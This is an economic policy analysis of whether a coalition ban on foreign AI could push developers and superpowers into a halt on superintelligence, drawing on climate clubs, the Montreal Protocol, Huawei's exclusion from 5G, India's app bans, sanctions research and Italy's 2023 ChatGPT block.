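With a target carbon price of $25 a ton, a 1% tariff left six regions outside, and tariffs of 3% or more secured all the possible gains from cooperation. At $50, a tariff of about 5% secured nearly all the gains. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring every region in. Cutting emissions was so expensive that most regions preferred to pay the tariff, and with so few members charging it, staying out cost little. At medium tariff rates, the average carbon price worldwide was lower with the $100 target than with the $50 one.

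Joining a halt agreement would burden a leading AI power far more than a carbon price of $25 would, so it is probably comparable to the highest carbon prices in Nordhaus's model, or to even higher ones. The penalty for staying out would also be weaker, because a market ban covers only an outsider's AI, while Nordhaus's tariff applies to all of its exports.

A total ban on foreign AI also differs from his tariff because it brings in no revenue and leaves users with fewer products. In his example for the United States, at $25 a ton with no tariff, the country is $8.2 billion a year better off outside the club. With a 4% tariff and the other rich countries already members, it is $44.1 billion better off inside. But $36.7 billion of that comes from charging tariffs on the remaining outsiders, because in the model a small tariff benefits the country that imposes it. Without those gains, the advantage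 of joining shrinks to $7.4 billion.

Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and he wants to change trade law to forbid it. This assumption matters most when the club is small. *Boon or Bane* (2018) finds that trade sanctions help a climate coalition grow only after it passes a certain size. The climate models do not show that the 20% threshold in Conjecture and ControlAI's treaty would be enough for AI.

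### CFCs and superintelligence

Smuggling was a problem even under the Montreal Protocol, which covered physical chemicals shipped in cylinders. In the 1990s criminals traded an estimated 20,000 tonnes of CFCs a year, often by passing off new CFCs as recycled ones, which were still legal. A rule that let people keep models they had downloaded before a ban would create the same opening, since a copy made yesterday is identical to one made last year. Copying a model would also be harder to detect than illegal CFC production, because it releases nothing into the air. In 2019 scientists used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace unexpected CFC emissions to eastern China.

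Finding a substitute for banned AI is less difficult than it first appears, at least for users. A company that loses access to a foreign chatbot can use an older model from a member country, which will be good enough for many tasks. But a government that wants superintelligence for the power it might bring has no safer version to buy, and its AI companies, unlike the CFC makers, cannot earn the same profits by selling a replacement.

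Barrett does not think Montreal's approach suits every problem. He calls its starting conditions "unusually favourable", since ozone loss harmed every country and preventing it was cheap. But *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* (2024), which he wrote with several co-authors, calls for more narrow, binding agreements on Montreal's model.

The biggest difference is what outsiders had to give up. South Korea wanted to keep selling electronics, and it did not expect CFCs to make it the most powerful country in the world. Conjecture and ControlAI doubt that isolation would stop a government that believes superintelligence is within reach, and a fund like Montreal's is no more likely to stop one. Countries with no AI industry might be easier to persuade, but they have no AI exports for a ban to threaten. A market ban is most likely to work on the countries most like South Korea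 in 1992, those with AI companies that sell abroad but have little hope of overtaking the leaders. These countries would be among the main holdouts only if the United States and China had already joined.

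## What did excluding Huawei from 5G networks achieve?

Unlike the Montreal Protocol's members, who wrote their trade rules into a treaty, the governments that shut Huawei out of their mobile networks acted one by one over more than a decade. Huawei is a Chinese company and the world's largest maker of the radio equipment that connects phones to a network. Its critics feared that Beijing could use this equipment to spy on other countries or cut off their communications, which Huawei denies. The case shows what can happen when allied countries close their markets to a leading technology company, although nobody was trying to bring China into an agreement. Huawei's published accounts are detailed enough to measure some of the damage.

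### From a warning to an unfinished law

In October 2012 the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives warned that equipment from Huawei and ZTE, a smaller Chinese supplier, endangered American networks. The warning had no legal force. Small and rural carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and it worked, as the House Homeland Security Committee recounts.

Australia was the first country to act on 5G, the generation of mobile networks that most operators began launching in 2019. In August 2018, its government told operators that they might not be able to protect a network if a supplier had to obey a foreign government. The guidance named no company, but Huawei said that it and ZTE could no longer supply 5G equipment in Australia.

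In May 2019 President Trump signed the executive order that the Commerce Department later used against Kaspersky. The department also put Huawei on the Entity List, which restricted what American suppliers could sell it. In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, stopped carriers from spending federal subsidies on Huawei's equipment, and in 2022 it stopped approving new Huawei equipment for the American market.

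In January 2020 the British government decided to keep Huawei out of the core of 5G networks, which controls the rest of the network, and to limit it to 35% of the less sensitive parts. In July it decided instead that operators could buy no new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and had to remove what they already had by the end of 2027.

In its 5G "toolbox" of January 2020, the European Union recommended that member states restrict risky suppliers but did not require them to. About ten of the 27 chose to exclude Huawei and ZTE, according to Agence Europe. Some of the others left the equipment in place because replacing it was expensive. Germany's interior ministry has had the power to bar components since 2021 but had not formally used it by November 2025, according to ERR's *Saksamaa seadustab uusi volitusi Hiina tehnoloogia tõrjumiseks*. Other German ministries were reluctant,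 partly because they feared Chinese retaliation.

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would make removal compulsory. The Commission, or any three member states, could start an investigation of a foreign country. If the investigation confirmed a risk, the Commission could list the country and then restrict or exclude suppliers based in or controlled from it. Mobile operators would have 36 months to remove key components after the list of risky suppliers came out. The plan covered 18 sectors, including electricity, water, cloud services and medical devices, according to Free Malaysia Today's *EU’s plan to phase out high-risk tech draws fire from China’s Huawei* (2026).

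Member states have since weakened the proposal twice. Their draft of 22 September dropped the 36-month deadline and made the timing depend on the level of risk, normal replacement cycles and the supply of alternatives, according to CNA's *European telcos may get more time to phase out high-risk suppliers*. In late November they also removed the power to list whole countries, though the EU could still ban individual suppliers, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*. The Netherlands had asked the EU to consider possible reprisals, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ΕΕ* (2026), and China had threatened "necessary measures" if the law took effect.

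Several governments also doubt that the EU has the authority to impose such a ban. In a case involving the Estonian operator Elisa Eesti, an adviser to the EU's highest court concluded that each member state decides how to protect its own security, according to Mondaq's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026). Member governments must still agree on a final text with the European Parliament, so almost seven years after the toolbox, EU law still does not require Huawei's removal.

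A market ban on non-members' AI would require the power to choose targets by country, which these governments gave up. They did so over a law that covered only critical sectors, and a ban on consumer and business AI would reach much further.

### What changed Britain's mind

American officials spent 2018 and 2019 warning allies that Huawei could not refuse an order from Beijing. Britain and Australia share intelligence with each other and with the United States, yet their experts still disagreed about what to do. Australia's signals intelligence agency held that 5G blurs the line between a network's core and its edge, so a hostile supplier anywhere would threaten the whole network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought it could manage the risk by keeping Huawei out of the core and capping its share elsewhere. It had years of experience with Huawei's products, which a special centre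 in Oxfordshire had examined since 2010. That centre found poor engineering, but the British authorities did not attribute the defects to the Chinese state.

The United States also threatened to share less intelligence. In February 2019 Mike Pompeo, the Secretary of State, said the United States could not share information with countries that put Huawei's technology in critical systems. The American ambassador in Berlin gave the German government a similar warning the following month. Britain still admitted Huawei in January 2020, and there is no public sign that the United States then cut back its cooperation. Cutting back would have hurt American agencies too, a weakness Barrett identifies in many threats of punishment.

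In May 2020 the US Commerce Department barred chipmakers anywhere in the world from using American technology to make chips that Huawei had designed, unless they had a licence. This threatened Huawei's supply from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made its most advanced chips. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its equipment around less familiar parts, and that it could no longer be confident of keeping future products secure. In July, Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, gave this as the reason for banning new purchases.

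Ministers also faced domestic pressure to exclude Huawei. In March, 38 Conservative members of parliament had rebelled against their own government over the company, and relations with China worsened during the pandemic and over Beijing's security law for Hong Kong. The chip rule also can't fully explain why operators had to remove 5G equipment that Huawei had already delivered, since that equipment contained the older chips. Dowden linked the removal requirement to the demands of members of parliament. Still, the chip rule was probably the deciding factor, because ministers had accepted Huawei despite the warnings and threats, then dropped it two months after the United States made its supply uncertain.

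A US-led coalition could use the same method to bring hesitant allies into a ban on Chinese AI. It could restrict the chips Chinese developers need until their services became less reliable or fell behind, which would give buyers a practical reason to stop using them. Middle powers would find this much harder without American help. The Netherlands could withhold chipmaking machines if it joined them, but the May 2020 rule depended on American technology in chip factories around the world.

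### The price of removal

In 2020 Congress set up a $1.9 billion programme, usually called "rip and replace", to pay American carriers with up to ten million customers for removing Huawei and ZTE equipment. The carriers' approved costs were $4.98 billion, so the FCC could at first promise to cover only about 40% of them. Congress authorised the remaining $3.08 billion in December 2024, twelve years after the House warning. The largest American operators had mostly avoided Huawei, so the country had little of the company's equipment, but it still faced a bill of about $5 billion.

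Britain depended on Huawei more heavily. Dowden estimated that the restrictions of January and July together would delay the spread of 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. The January limits accounted for half of that cost. The ban on new purchases added up to £500 million and another year's delay, and the removal order accounted for most of the rest. These forecasts may have been too high for some firms. BT, one of the largest operators, had expected to spend about £500 million on meeting the January limits and said in July that it could meet the stricter rules within the same sum. The long deadline probably helped, because it let operators replace much of their equipment when they would have done so anyway.

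In October 2022, the British government gave operators until the end of December 2023, instead of January 2023, to remove Huawei from the core of their networks. The deadline for removing Huawei from 5G altogether stayed at 2027.

In September 2026 the head of Deutsche Telekom and 16 other European telecoms executives wrote that replacing high-risk equipment could cost up to €40 billion and take money away from new fibre and mobile networks. Their companies would have to pay, so they have an interest in a high estimate. Their figure is far larger than the British one, but it is an upper limit and covers many more countries, so a direct comparison would be misleading.

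None of these figures includes losses from retaliation, such as Ericsson's after Sweden banned Huawei and ZTE from its 5G networks in October 2020. Ericsson, a Swedish company, opposed the ban even though Huawei was its main rival and Ericsson stood to gain in Sweden. Its sales in China fell sharply the next year.

### What Huawei lost

Huawei's revenue kept growing for two years after Australia's ban, reaching a record 891 billion yuan in 2020, but fell 29% in 2021. The table combines Huawei's annual figures, including those in its *Annual Report 2021*, with the 2025 results in TelecomLead's *Huawei 2025 Revenue Growth Slows to 2.2%*. Huawei regrouped its businesses after 2021, so its latest infrastructure figure is not directly comparable with the older ones.

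| Revenue, billion yuan | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Carrier (equipment for telecoms operators) | 296.7 | 302.6 | 281.5 | – |
| Enterprise (other business customers) | 89.7 | 100.3 | 102.4 | – |
| Infrastructure (new grouping) | – | – | – | 375.0 |
| Consumer (phones and other devices) | 467.3 | 482.9 | 243.4 | 344.5 |
| Everything else | 5.1 | 5.5 | 9.5 | 161.4 |
| Total | 858.8 | 891.4 | 636.8 | 880.9 |

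Huawei's consumer business accounted for 94% of the fall in its revenue in 2021. Consumer revenue halved, while revenue from telecoms operators, the customers that the network bans affected, fell by only 7%. Deccan Herald's *China's Huawei Technologies posts 2.2% growth in annual revenue* (2026) attributes the collapse of the phone business to American limits on Huawei's access to advanced chips and Google's Android system. Huawei had also sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, in November 2020, which moved some revenue to another company. But that sale also resulted from the American limits, because Huawei could not get enough parts.

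The regional figures support this explanation. Huawei's revenue fell by 31% in China, which had not excluded it, and by 27% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. If bans on network equipment had caused most of the decline, revenue should have fallen much less in China than in Europe.

The effect of the network bans alone is harder to determine. The 7% fall in carrier revenue also reflects how quickly Chinese operators were building 5G, and the chip controls affected network equipment as well as phones. Operators also replace suppliers slowly. A British operator, for example, could keep using its Huawei equipment for years, so much of the lost business would appear only later, when operators ordered replacements from other companies. Huawei might have grown much faster in Europe without the bans, and its accounts would not show that lost growth.

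Market share gives a better idea of the long-term effect. Huawei had 31.3% of the world market for mobile network equipment in 2023, according to the research firm Dell'Oro. TelecomLead's *Huawei maintains top spot in RAN market amid stabilization* (2025) reports that its share grew in 2024. It grew again in 2025. Huawei was still first in the first half of 2026, according to Fierce Network's *RAN market growth continues in 2Q 2026, says Dell’Oro Group* (2026). A broader Dell'Oro count, which includes fixed-network equipment, put Huawei's share at about 28% in 2019 and 31% in 2024.

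Much of this strength comes from China. Omdia, another research firm, ranked Huawei second to Ericsson outside China in 2025 and third in Europe, behind Ericsson and Nokia, but first in the Middle East and Africa and in Latin America, according to TelecomTV's *RAN market stabilises at $35bn* (2026). Barred AI developers might look for customers in the same places. The network bans therefore shut Huawei out of some rich markets without removing it from the top of the industry. They probably limited its growth, but these figures don't show by how much.

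The chip controls harmed Huawei more than the 5G bans did, though it has recovered from much of the damage. It returned to advanced phones in 2023 with a chip made in China, and its consumer revenue rose by 38% in 2024, according to Value the Markets' *China's telecoms giant Huawei Technologies says its profit fell 28%* (2025). In 2025, consumer revenue was still 29% below its 2020 level, but total revenue was almost back at its peak, and 70% of it came from China. These figures are not adjusted for inflation.

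Huawei also raised its spending on research and development from 142.7 billion yuan in 2021, the year its revenue collapsed, to 192.3 billion in 2025. Some of this money goes into AI chips that could replace American ones, and ByteDance and Alibaba are now testing Huawei's chips. This suggests that a market ban may not slow AI development by reducing developers' income, because a company with a large home market and a supportive government can lose foreign customers and still spend more on research. But Huawei was already very profitable when the restrictions began, and a young AI company that depends on investors might have to cut its spending much sooner.

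### Network operators and AI users

Governments could enforce the Huawei bans because they already knew who had to comply. A mobile operator needs a licence to use radio frequencies, and few companies have one. When Britain made its policy legally binding in October 2022, it sent orders to 35 telecoms companies. The American replacement programme approved 126 applications. The countries that restricted Huawei probably have hundreds of network operators in total, whereas millions of businesses and private users could be running a foreign AI model.

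An inspector can find an antenna on a mast and confirm its removal. Operators also rely on the manufacturer for spare parts and software updates, much as Kaspersky's customers relied on updates, so the equipment gets harder to use once the supplier has left. A downloaded model doesn't get harder to use when its developer leaves, and a user who deletes one copy may have another.

In other ways AI would be easier to replace than telecoms equipment, because changing a chatbot requires no work on masts. A business that uses a foreign model through an API may need only to connect its software to another provider and test the results. Models built deep into a product are harder to replace, and the House committees estimate that doing so can take months. For hosted services, a government could also concentrate on the large cloud companies and app stores, which are few enough to supervise much as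 it supervises telecoms operators.

Countries that banned Huawei also had good substitutes. Ericsson and Nokia already sold 5G equipment and kept improving it, and operators retired some of their old Huawei equipment every year anyway, so the bans became easier to comply with over time. A halt coalition's ban would become harder to comply with, because the training limits would hold back the coalition's own models and its users would give up more each year by obeying the ban.

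## How much would non-member developers lose?

Huawei kept raising its research budget after it lost foreign customers, partly because it had a huge market at home. Whether AI developers could do the same depends on how much they earn in coalition countries and how much of that a ban would really take away. A simple formula gives the loss:

*Loss = revenue × coalition share × (1 − leakage) × (1 − replacement)*

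The coalition share is the fraction of a developer's revenue from customers in member states. Leakage is the fraction of those sales that continues despite the ban, for instance through a reseller in a third country. Replacement is the fraction of the lost sales that the developer makes up in markets that stay open.

A developer that earns $100 million a year, $30 million of it in the coalition, would lose $24 million if 20% of its coalition sales continued despite the ban. If new customers elsewhere replaced 25% of that loss, it would recover $6 million, leaving a net loss of $18 million, or 18% of its revenue. At these rates, any developer loses 60% of its coalition revenue. The rates are invented, since nobody has tried such a ban, but applying the same ones to every company allows comparisons between them.

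A developer that loses revenue to a ban does not necessarily lose capacity to build AI, because it can use the chips that served its lost customers for something else. Anthropic spent about $5 billion on expensive short-term computing capacity in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors, which suggests that the company was short of chips. A ban would let a company in that position serve its remaining customers more cheaply or use the spare chips to train new models, which is what the coalition wants to prevent.

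### What the accounts show

Few developers publish their AI revenue by region. Anthropic's figures became known through its stock-market listing, and Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that the United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of its 2025 sales. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but no regional split is public. The other figures in the table come from company accounts and listing documents, except Moonshot's, which Chinese media reported in early 2026.

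The last column applies the 60% to the largest coalition that could bar each developer. That coalition is every country except the United States and China for the American companies, and every country except China for the Chinese companies.

| Developer | Revenue | Share from abroad | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $33.2 billion (January–September 2026) | just over a third (2025) | about 21% |
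| OpenAI | $10 billion (July–September 2026) | unpublished | unknown |
| Alphabet (Google), all businesses | $350 billion (2024) | 51% | about 31% |
| MiniMax | $79 million (2025) | over 70% | over 42% |
| Moonshot | unpublished | reportedly over half | over 30% |
| Zhipu | 312 million yuan (2024) | small | small |
| Alibaba, all businesses | 996 billion yuan (year to March 2025) | unpublished for AI | unknown |
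| DeepSeek | unpublished | unpublished | unknown |

Anthropic would lose 21% only if every other country where it sells joined the coalition. It would lose much less if the coalition just met Conjecture and ControlAI's threshold of 20% of world GDP. The United States and China together produce about 43% of world output, so such a coalition would make up about 35% of the economy outside those two countries. If Anthropic's foreign sales were proportional to GDP, about 12% of its revenue would come from the coalition and it would lose about 7%.

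A 7% loss is small for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Sacra puts its revenue at $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third. At that pace, Anthropic would make up the loss in about three weeks. Growth will slow at some point, and the same ban would then hurt more.

Counting users would give a very different impression, since nearly 80% of consumer use of Anthropic's Claude came from outside the United States in September 2025, according to the company (Reuters, *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US*, 2025). But subscriptions brought in only $789 million of Anthropic's $4.6 billion in revenue that year. Most of the rest came from customers who pay by usage, many of them businesses.

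The regional split could also understate Anthropic's exposure. If it assigns revenue by customers' billing addresses, a software company in California counts as American even when its product runs on Claude and sells mostly in Europe. A ban that covered AI inside other products would affect those sales too. Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so the location of their users could change the estimate considerably.

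OpenAI could absorb lost sales less easily, because it already made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. If a third of its revenue came from the coalition, a ban would cost it $2 billion a quarter in sales, though it would save the cost of serving those customers. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* puts its annualised revenue, the latest rate of sales projected over a year, at about $50 billion, and explains that the $70 billion in some September reports came from a miscalculation by investors. Only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay, but OpenAI has just begun to show advertisements, so a ban would also reduce the audience it can offer advertisers.

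How much Google would lose depends mostly on how the coalition defines AI. Its parent company, Alphabet, earns most of its revenue from advertising and doesn't report sales of its Gemini models by region. A ban on the Gemini app alone would barely affect Alphabet's total revenue. But Google also builds Gemini into its search engine and office software. If the ban covered those products, Google would have to offer versions without Gemini or risk losing far more of its foreign revenue.

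### Chinese developers and free weights

MiniMax, which makes chatbots and video tools, is the most exposed company in the table, but it is tiny. Losing 42% of its 2025 revenue would cost it $33 million, an amount Anthropic took in every four or five hours in the third quarter of 2026. The loss of most of its foreign customers might ruin MiniMax, but it would hardly persuade Beijing to give up advanced AI.

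Companies that matter more to the Chinese government have less to lose. Zhipu earned about 85% of its 2024 revenue by installing models on customers' own computers, mainly in China. Alibaba's cloud business, which includes its AI services, brought in 118 billion yuan in the year to March 2025, about 12% of group revenue. If a tenth of that cloud revenue came from the coalition, a ban would cost Alibaba about 12 billion yuan a year, or 1.2% of group revenue. In February 2025, Alibaba announced plans to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

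DeepSeek gives away its weights and its chatbot and charges low prices for its API. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns it, paid for its early models. DeepSeek could lose millions of users to a ban without losing much money.

Moonshot publishes its models' weights and also sells subscriptions and API access. Sacra notes that American hosting companies such as Fireworks offer Moonshot's Kimi K3 on computers in the United States. If a ban shut those services down, the hosts would lose the income, and Moonshot would lose only what the hosts had to pay it under its licence or a contract. Moonshot might also lose customers later, since developers who try a model through an American host may go on to buy from Moonshot directly.

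### How the three coalitions compare

A middle-power coalition would bar all eight companies, but the American companies could still sell in the United States, and the Chinese companies could still sell in both China and the United States. Anthropic would face a loss of between 7% and 21%.

A ban by a US-led group without China would not apply to the three American companies, but it would cut MiniMax and Moonshot off from most of their foreign customers. Alibaba, Zhipu and probably DeepSeek would lose much less. This coalition would have the most leverage over young companies that sell abroad because competition in China keeps prices low.

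If the United States and China led the coalition together, it would bar none of the eight. The developers left outside would be small, but some could depend heavily on sales in the coalition. If France stayed out, for example, Mistral would lose access to the United States and the rest of Europe. At the same two rates, a developer with 80% of its sales in the coalition would lose 48% of its revenue. The actual loss would probably be larger, because few open markets would remain in which to replace those sales. If the developer could replace only 5% of its lost sales, it would lose 61% of its revenue.

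### Investors would react first

AI companies base their spending on sales they expect years from now. By early November 2026, Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, compared with nine-month revenue of $33.24 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its plans rely on growth both at home and abroad. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that future American limits on chip exports could "constrain our international expansion", according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue*. A market ban would constrain that expansion more directly than export limits would.

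Anthropic could get out of some of these contracts. From 2027, it can end a deal to rent computing power from SpaceX with 90 days' notice. But where a contract has no such clause, Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*).

Investors would therefore care about a ban even before it took effect. In a standard textbook model, a company is worth next year's profit divided by the difference between the return investors demand and the rate at which profits grow. If investors want 10% a year and expect profits to grow by 6%, the company is worth 25 times next year's profit. If the prospect of closed markets lowers expected growth to 5%, the company's value falls by a fifth, to 20 times next year's profit. If investors also consider the company riskier, they will demand a higher return,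 which lowers its value further.

A lower valuation makes raising money more expensive. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November by selling about 980 million shares at $83 each. At half that price, it would have had to sell twice as many shares to raise the same amount. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company would like to borrow in the debt markets at some point, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Lenders would charge more if they doubted its future sales.

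Valuations in this industry can change quickly. In early October 2026 prospective investors thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a company briefing, and to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell on 5 November, as The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) recounts. These declines happened without any country closing its market. But the shares then rose 17% on their first day of trading, so investors can also regain confidence within weeks. A ban by a small coalition might do serious damage if investors were already nervous, but almost none in a boom.

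Higher financing costs would not stop training immediately. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, nearly twice the $69.8 billion of commitments due within a year. OpenAI, which loses more than it earns, would probably be affected sooner if investors became less willing to fund it. Chinese developers could turn to their government, which has strategic reasons to support them.

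Members of a middle-power coalition also supply some of this capital. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic offered its shares to the public in Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, Britain and parts of Europe. GIC, a Singaporean state fund, co-led a $30 billion funding round in February. Members could forbid such investments, but that would be a separate measure from a market ban, and American investors might replace the lost capital.

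### What India's app ban changed

India has carried out the largest experiment in shutting a rival's software out of a consumer market. In June 2020, after Chinese troops killed 20 Indian soldiers in a border clash, it blocked 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok and WeChat. By the end of November it had blocked more than 260.

TikTok lost about 200 million users in India, its largest audience outside China. A source close to its owner, ByteDance, told the Chinese business magazine Caixin that the company might lose $6 billion. TikTok was earning little there at the time, so most of the $6 billion was growth the company had hoped for. ByteDance's total revenue more than doubled in 2020, to about $34 billion.

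China's government protested that India's app ban broke world trade rules, but did not give way on the border. The two countries agreed on patrols at the last contested points only in October 2024, and there is no sign that the ban influenced the agreement. But India had never said what China would have to do for the ban to be lifted, so the case is a poor test of bans that clearly state such a condition.

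Companies were more flexible than the Chinese government. Tencent had published PUBG Mobile in India for the game's South Korean developer. Within a week of India's ban on the game, the developer took back the Indian rights, and in 2021 it released a new version for India. A barred AI company might likewise restructure to regain its customers. The coalition would have achieved something if the company moved its research to a member state and accepted the training limits, even if its home government kept its policy, but the ban would have failed if the company only found a local partner to sell the same models.

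### When economic sanctions work

Research on sanctions gives little reason to expect that moderate losses will change a major policy. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Gary Hufbauer and colleagues examined 204 uses of sanctions since the First World War and judged 34% at least partly successful. Sanctions worked about half the time when the aim was modest, such as freeing a prisoner, and about 30% of the time when the aim was a major policy change.

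The political scientist Robert Pape thought even this was too generous. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he reviewed the 40 successes counted in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He argued that in many of the others, military force had decided the outcome or the target had never really conceded.

Counts like these can miss cases where the threat of sanctions was enough, as Nicholas Miller argues about nuclear weapons in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). From the late 1970s, American law threatened to cut off aid to countries that sought such weapons. According to Miller, governments that depended on the United States mostly stayed away from nuclear programmes after that. Those that went ahead had less to lose, and sanctions against them usually failed. A market ban might similarly discourage countries that have not begun a programme to build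 superintelligence, but do little to stop those that already have one.

Hufbauer and colleagues also found that sanctions work better against friends and close trading partners than against enemies, which might encourage middle powers allied to the United States. But the countries that impose sanctions usually have much larger economies than their targets, and a coalition with 20% of world GDP would have a smaller economy than the United States.

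### Would a superpower give way?

Conjecture and ControlAI rely on pressure that increases as the coalition grows, though they concede that it may fail once a superpower believes superintelligence is near. In the formula, each new member raises the coalition share and leaves developers fewer places to replace lost sales.

Leicht doubts that the process would get that far, because he thinks no US government would yield. He accepts that access to a vital market can change how companies develop their products, but he thinks this leverage is running out. He argues that it worked for European privacy law because officials could build up the rules while few politicians were paying attention. AI is now a matter for presidents and prime ministers, and a developer that finds a foreign rule too burdensome can ask the American government for help.

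In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, which fell mainly on large American technology companies. Canada dropped the tax two days later. A market ban would threaten American companies with much larger losses, so Washington would have more reason to fight it.

Leicht also calls the treaty an all-in strategy with "great rewards for defection". In a coalition of ten equal members, for example, a country that leaves regains all of its own access to the best foreign AI, while the pressure on developers falls by only a tenth. The United States could also offer one member at a time an extra reward for leaving, such as lower tariffs or more chips.

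The treaty's designers have replied to similar objections from other critics. They say concerns about timing are why their plan includes harsher measures and a right of self-defence. They would be surprised if a coalition formed so quickly that it never had to use any of its penalties. In a bad case, they hope economic pressure would slow the superpowers' programmes and give middle powers time to prepare military deterrence.

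They admit that their first version did not deal with American pressure on individual members. One possible remedy is a very heavy penalty for leaving. This would discourage members from defecting, but it would also make countries more reluctant to join, and the treaty cannot take effect until enough of them do.

Their main answer is that members must believe in the danger. A government that joined for superficial reasons might easily change its mind. But they argue that a trade deal would hardly tempt a government whose leaders thought that even the best outcome of superintelligence was permanent American domination of their country. This is plausible, but it requires many governments to reach a conclusion that few have reached so far, and to hold to it through elections.

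Forethought, a research group, recommends nearly the opposite course. It wants middle powers to adopt the best American AI as widely as they can, so that cutting them off would cost the developers more, and to use their role in chipmaking to bargain for continued access. If the United States seemed about to dominate the world, Forethought wants the middle powers to first demand a pause, which it thinks Washington might refuse. Heavy use would raise the coalition share in the formula, making a later ban more damaging to developers. But by then the members' own companies would depend on those models, and developers would have more reason to doubt that member governments would impose a ban.

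## What would the ban cost the coalition's own users?

The heavy use of American AI that Forethought recommends would also make a later ban harder on the coalition's own users. They would have to replace the foreign models they already rely on and then do without any improvements made outside the coalition. The best-studied case of a country suddenly losing an AI service is Italy in 2023.

### Italy without ChatGPT

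On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ruled that ChatGPT violated privacy law, and OpenAI blocked visitors with Italian internet addresses. The company restored access on 28 April after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The ban came without warning and applied only in Italy, so economists could compare Italians with similar people in other European countries.

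Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the daily chance of releasing a finished version of software fell by about half, from about 2.4% to 1.2%, for two working days and then recovered. Broader measures of output did not change significantly.

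Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which uses data on more than 36,000 programmers to compare the four working days after the ban with four in the week before. They found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to record any work on the first two working days, perhaps because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code or distracting them. Experienced programmers resolved slightly fewer bug reports and other open tasks. A different study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimates that Italian users' productivity fell by 8.7% in the first week, so researchers disagree about whether programmers became less productive.

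These studies probably understate the effect of a complete ban. Italian searches for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, jumped on the first working day of the ban, and GitHub's AI coding assistant, Copilot, kept working.

Share prices suggest a larger cost. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) sorted Italian companies by how much of their work ChatGPT could do and compared them with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, shares in the companies where ChatGPT could do more of the work did about 9% worse than shares in those where it could do less, and small and new companies suffered most. The Italian stock market as a whole did not change significantly.

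Lost work can't explain a difference of 9%, because a company worth 25 times its annual profit would lose only about 0.3% of its value if it earned nothing for a month. Bertomeu and colleagues found no notable rebound in the two months after ChatGPT returned, and they suggest that investors may have worried about future regulation. If so, the difference reflects fear of a lasting ban more than the effect of losing ChatGPT for a month.

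The same economists have better evidence that the block changed how people worked. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, found that Italian financial analysts used less AI during the block and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies.

ChatGPT was four months old when Italy lost access to it, and few companies had built products around it. A ban today would interrupt customer service, programming and other work that companies have reorganised around AI, and it would last longer than Italy's four-week ban.

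### Three weeks without Fable and Mythos

Supplier countries can also cut off access. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. It therefore turned both models off for everyone, including Americans, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

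The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for and address such risks, and Fable returned the next day. In July Anthropic still offered Mythos only to approved American institutions.

There is little public information on how customers coped. Lawyers advised them to find every internal tool that used the two models and either disable it or send its requests to another model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so many customers probably switched to those. The two models had been out for only a few days, so customers had little time to become dependent on them. A market ban would remove all of a developer's models,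 including the older ones that customers could switch to in June.

For middle powers, the episode weakens one argument against a ban, because Washington can already take away the American AI they would be giving up. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron of France warned that the United States' ability to "turn off the switch" overnight would harm American AI companies as well as the economies that depend on them, according to National Law Review.

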